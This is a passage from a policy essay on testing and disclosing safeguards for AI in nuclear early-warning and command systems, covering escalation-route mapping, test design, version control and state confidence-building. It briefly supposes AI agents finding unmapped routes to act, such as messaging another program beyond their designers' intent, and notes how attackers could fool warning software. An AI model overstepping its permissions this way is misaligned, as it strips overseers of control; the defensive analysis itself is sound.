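If the map shows that an alert can still change the forces' status without passing through someone with the authority to refuse, the ban on automated escalation is incomplete. A map of the American system in June 1980 would have shown a route from a faulty circuit to the bombers' engines, because the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had little authority to refuse. Engineers could then confirm the map by sending every possible alert through a copy of the system without any human input. No simulated unit should change its status.

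Williams notes that governments are already using AI agents, programs that plan and adapt with little human control. An agent might find a route that nobody had mapped, for instance by sending a message to another program. Testers would therefore have to map everything the software has permission to do, including actions its designers didn't intend. They would also have to give the people on the map wrong recommendations in drills to check that they refuse them.

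This third test has the clearest rule for stopping a deployment, because a single open route is enough. For the other two, someone has to set a threshold in advance, such as the largest share of faults that may cross between channels, because setting it afterward would make it too easy to approve whatever the system achieved.

### Why a passed test may not mean much

Testers have no data from a real nuclear attack and, as Chatham House points out, little from nuclear crises. They can simulate an attack, but if they use the same simulation that trained the software, they will learn only whether it can handle the kind of attack it was trained on. Separate teams could write the training and test simulations, but both teams would still have to guess what a real attack would look like.

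Testers could replay past false alarms, but these cases are famous. A language model has probably read many accounts of the Petrov incident, so if it correctly dismisses a new satellite system's report of five missiles, it may only be recognizing the story. Testers would need to change the details enough to disguise the case.

Testing each part separately doesn't show how the parts behave together. Shanahan argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command and control in a real crisis, which makes exercises crucial but insufficient. NORAD's Pathfinder program alone combines data from more than 300 sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner. Even 300 sensors form 44,850 pairs that could fail together, not counting groups of three or more.

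Secrecy limits who can test the safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, who thought testing was lagging behind the development of new uses. Policymakers often didn't know enough about current models to write precise rules, and AI developers often didn't know enough about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave there. A good test needs both kinds of knowledge, but few AI experts will have clearance to see the warning system.

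Test results also go out of date as developers update a model. If they update it every month and a full set of tests takes six months, each version is six months old by the time it passes. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning already requires strict control of equipment and procedures, partly through configuration control boards. Such a board could treat each new version of a model as a new part and require fresh tests. But known security flaws might remain unfixed while the board waits for results, so it would need a shorter set of tests for urgent repairs.

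### What could states show each other?

A rival gains little from another state's private tests if it learns nothing about them. Supporters of fail-safe reviews nevertheless think the main advantage is that states can conduct them without negotiating. In a joint statement with partner organizations, the European Leadership Network (2026) called on all nuclear states to strengthen their safeguards and noted that this would require no treaty or verification. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026) published an argument that such reviews could also build confidence between rivals, partly because each state can act alone.

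That second claim is harder to support. A review that finds and fixes a fault makes a state safer even if nobody else hears of it, but it reassures a rival only if the rival believes it took place and was thorough. Berghofer admits that Russia and China might not respond to greater openness by Western states. Still, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops on this with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, so there is some interest outside the United States.

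Hayes calls sharing warning procedures "a necessary and minimum starting point" for meeting the obligation under the laws of war to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. Strategic Command uses many terms that its adversaries don't know, which he thinks makes it harder to cooperate on reducing risks. In battlefield warning, for example, a "false report" is a report that an operator released about an event that didn't happen or didn't meet the criteria. A "mission failure" is a real event that met the criteria but that the operator didn't report. Two states that agreed on such definitions could discuss both kinds of error without revealing how often they make them.

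States have more experience with sharing launch data. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched American warning data together, in case the Y2K computer bug caused a false alarm. Later in 2000 the two countries agreed to make the arrangement permanent by opening a joint center in Moscow, but disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, relations then worsened, and the center never opened.

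Such a center would have been most useful in a case like the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when the written notice never reached the radar crew. It would have helped Petrov less in 1983, because an American officer would have denied launching missiles even during a real attack. Shared data is more convincing when a third country launches, because neither side then has the same reason to lie. Advance notices also cover only planned launches. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement didn't help in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan.

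No comparable exchange exists for AI. Kimball wants military officials in nuclear states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits of how they manage the risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The same issue has a second article on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations. (Both are for subscribers.)

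*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that verification between states would be daunting even with intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could replace its software an hour after they left. A state could invite foreign observers to a drill in which its officers decide how to respond to false data in one channel of a copy of its system. The observers would learn how the state wants its officers to behave, but couldn't confirm that the real system works the same way.

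### Would disclosure help an attacker?

A serious objection to publishing some details of how a warning system works is that they may help an attacker fool or disable it. An attacker who knows how bright a plume must be before the software reports it could try to stay below that level. Knowing when a radar is out of service, or what crews do after both satellite ground sites fail, would help in planning a surprise attack.

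Other information is much less useful to an attacker. A state that announces a two-sensor rule tells its enemies that they must create two matching false signals to provoke a launch, which is harder than creating one. Any competent enemy already knows that satellites and radars are worth disabling, so the announcement would probably add little incentive to disable one kind of sensor and delay confirmation. The rule also doesn't need to be secret, because it should protect against accidents whether or not anyone knows about it.

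Secrecy can also protect less than officials think. Hayes notes that readers can easily fill in many of the redactions in Strategic Command's instruction using public information, much of it from the command itself. One redacted location is a satellite relay station on Guam, but researchers have identified the exact site and followed its construction in satellite photographs since November 2024. This doesn't justify releasing everything else, since satellite photographs can't reveal the redacted deadlines and contingency rules.

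France publishes some of what a rival would want to know in its defense code, which describes how the country controls its nuclear weapons and separates the people responsible for security from those who would carry out an order. Berghofer considers this proof that a state can be open about safeguards without revealing secrets. A government could do the same for AI by publishing which steps require a human decision, what kinds of sensor must agree and how it tests both, while keeping thresholds, outages and backup procedures secret.

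Failed tests are the hardest results to share, because an attacker could exploit an unrepaired fault. They are also the most informative, since rivals have little reason to believe a state that reports only successes. One compromise is to publish a failure after repairing it. The United States did something similar after the false alarms of June 1980, when senators and government auditors publicly described the alarms and the repairs within about a year. Soviet officers could read how a faulty circuit had made nonexistent missiles appear on American screens, but NORAD had by then corrected the weaknesses that allowed it.
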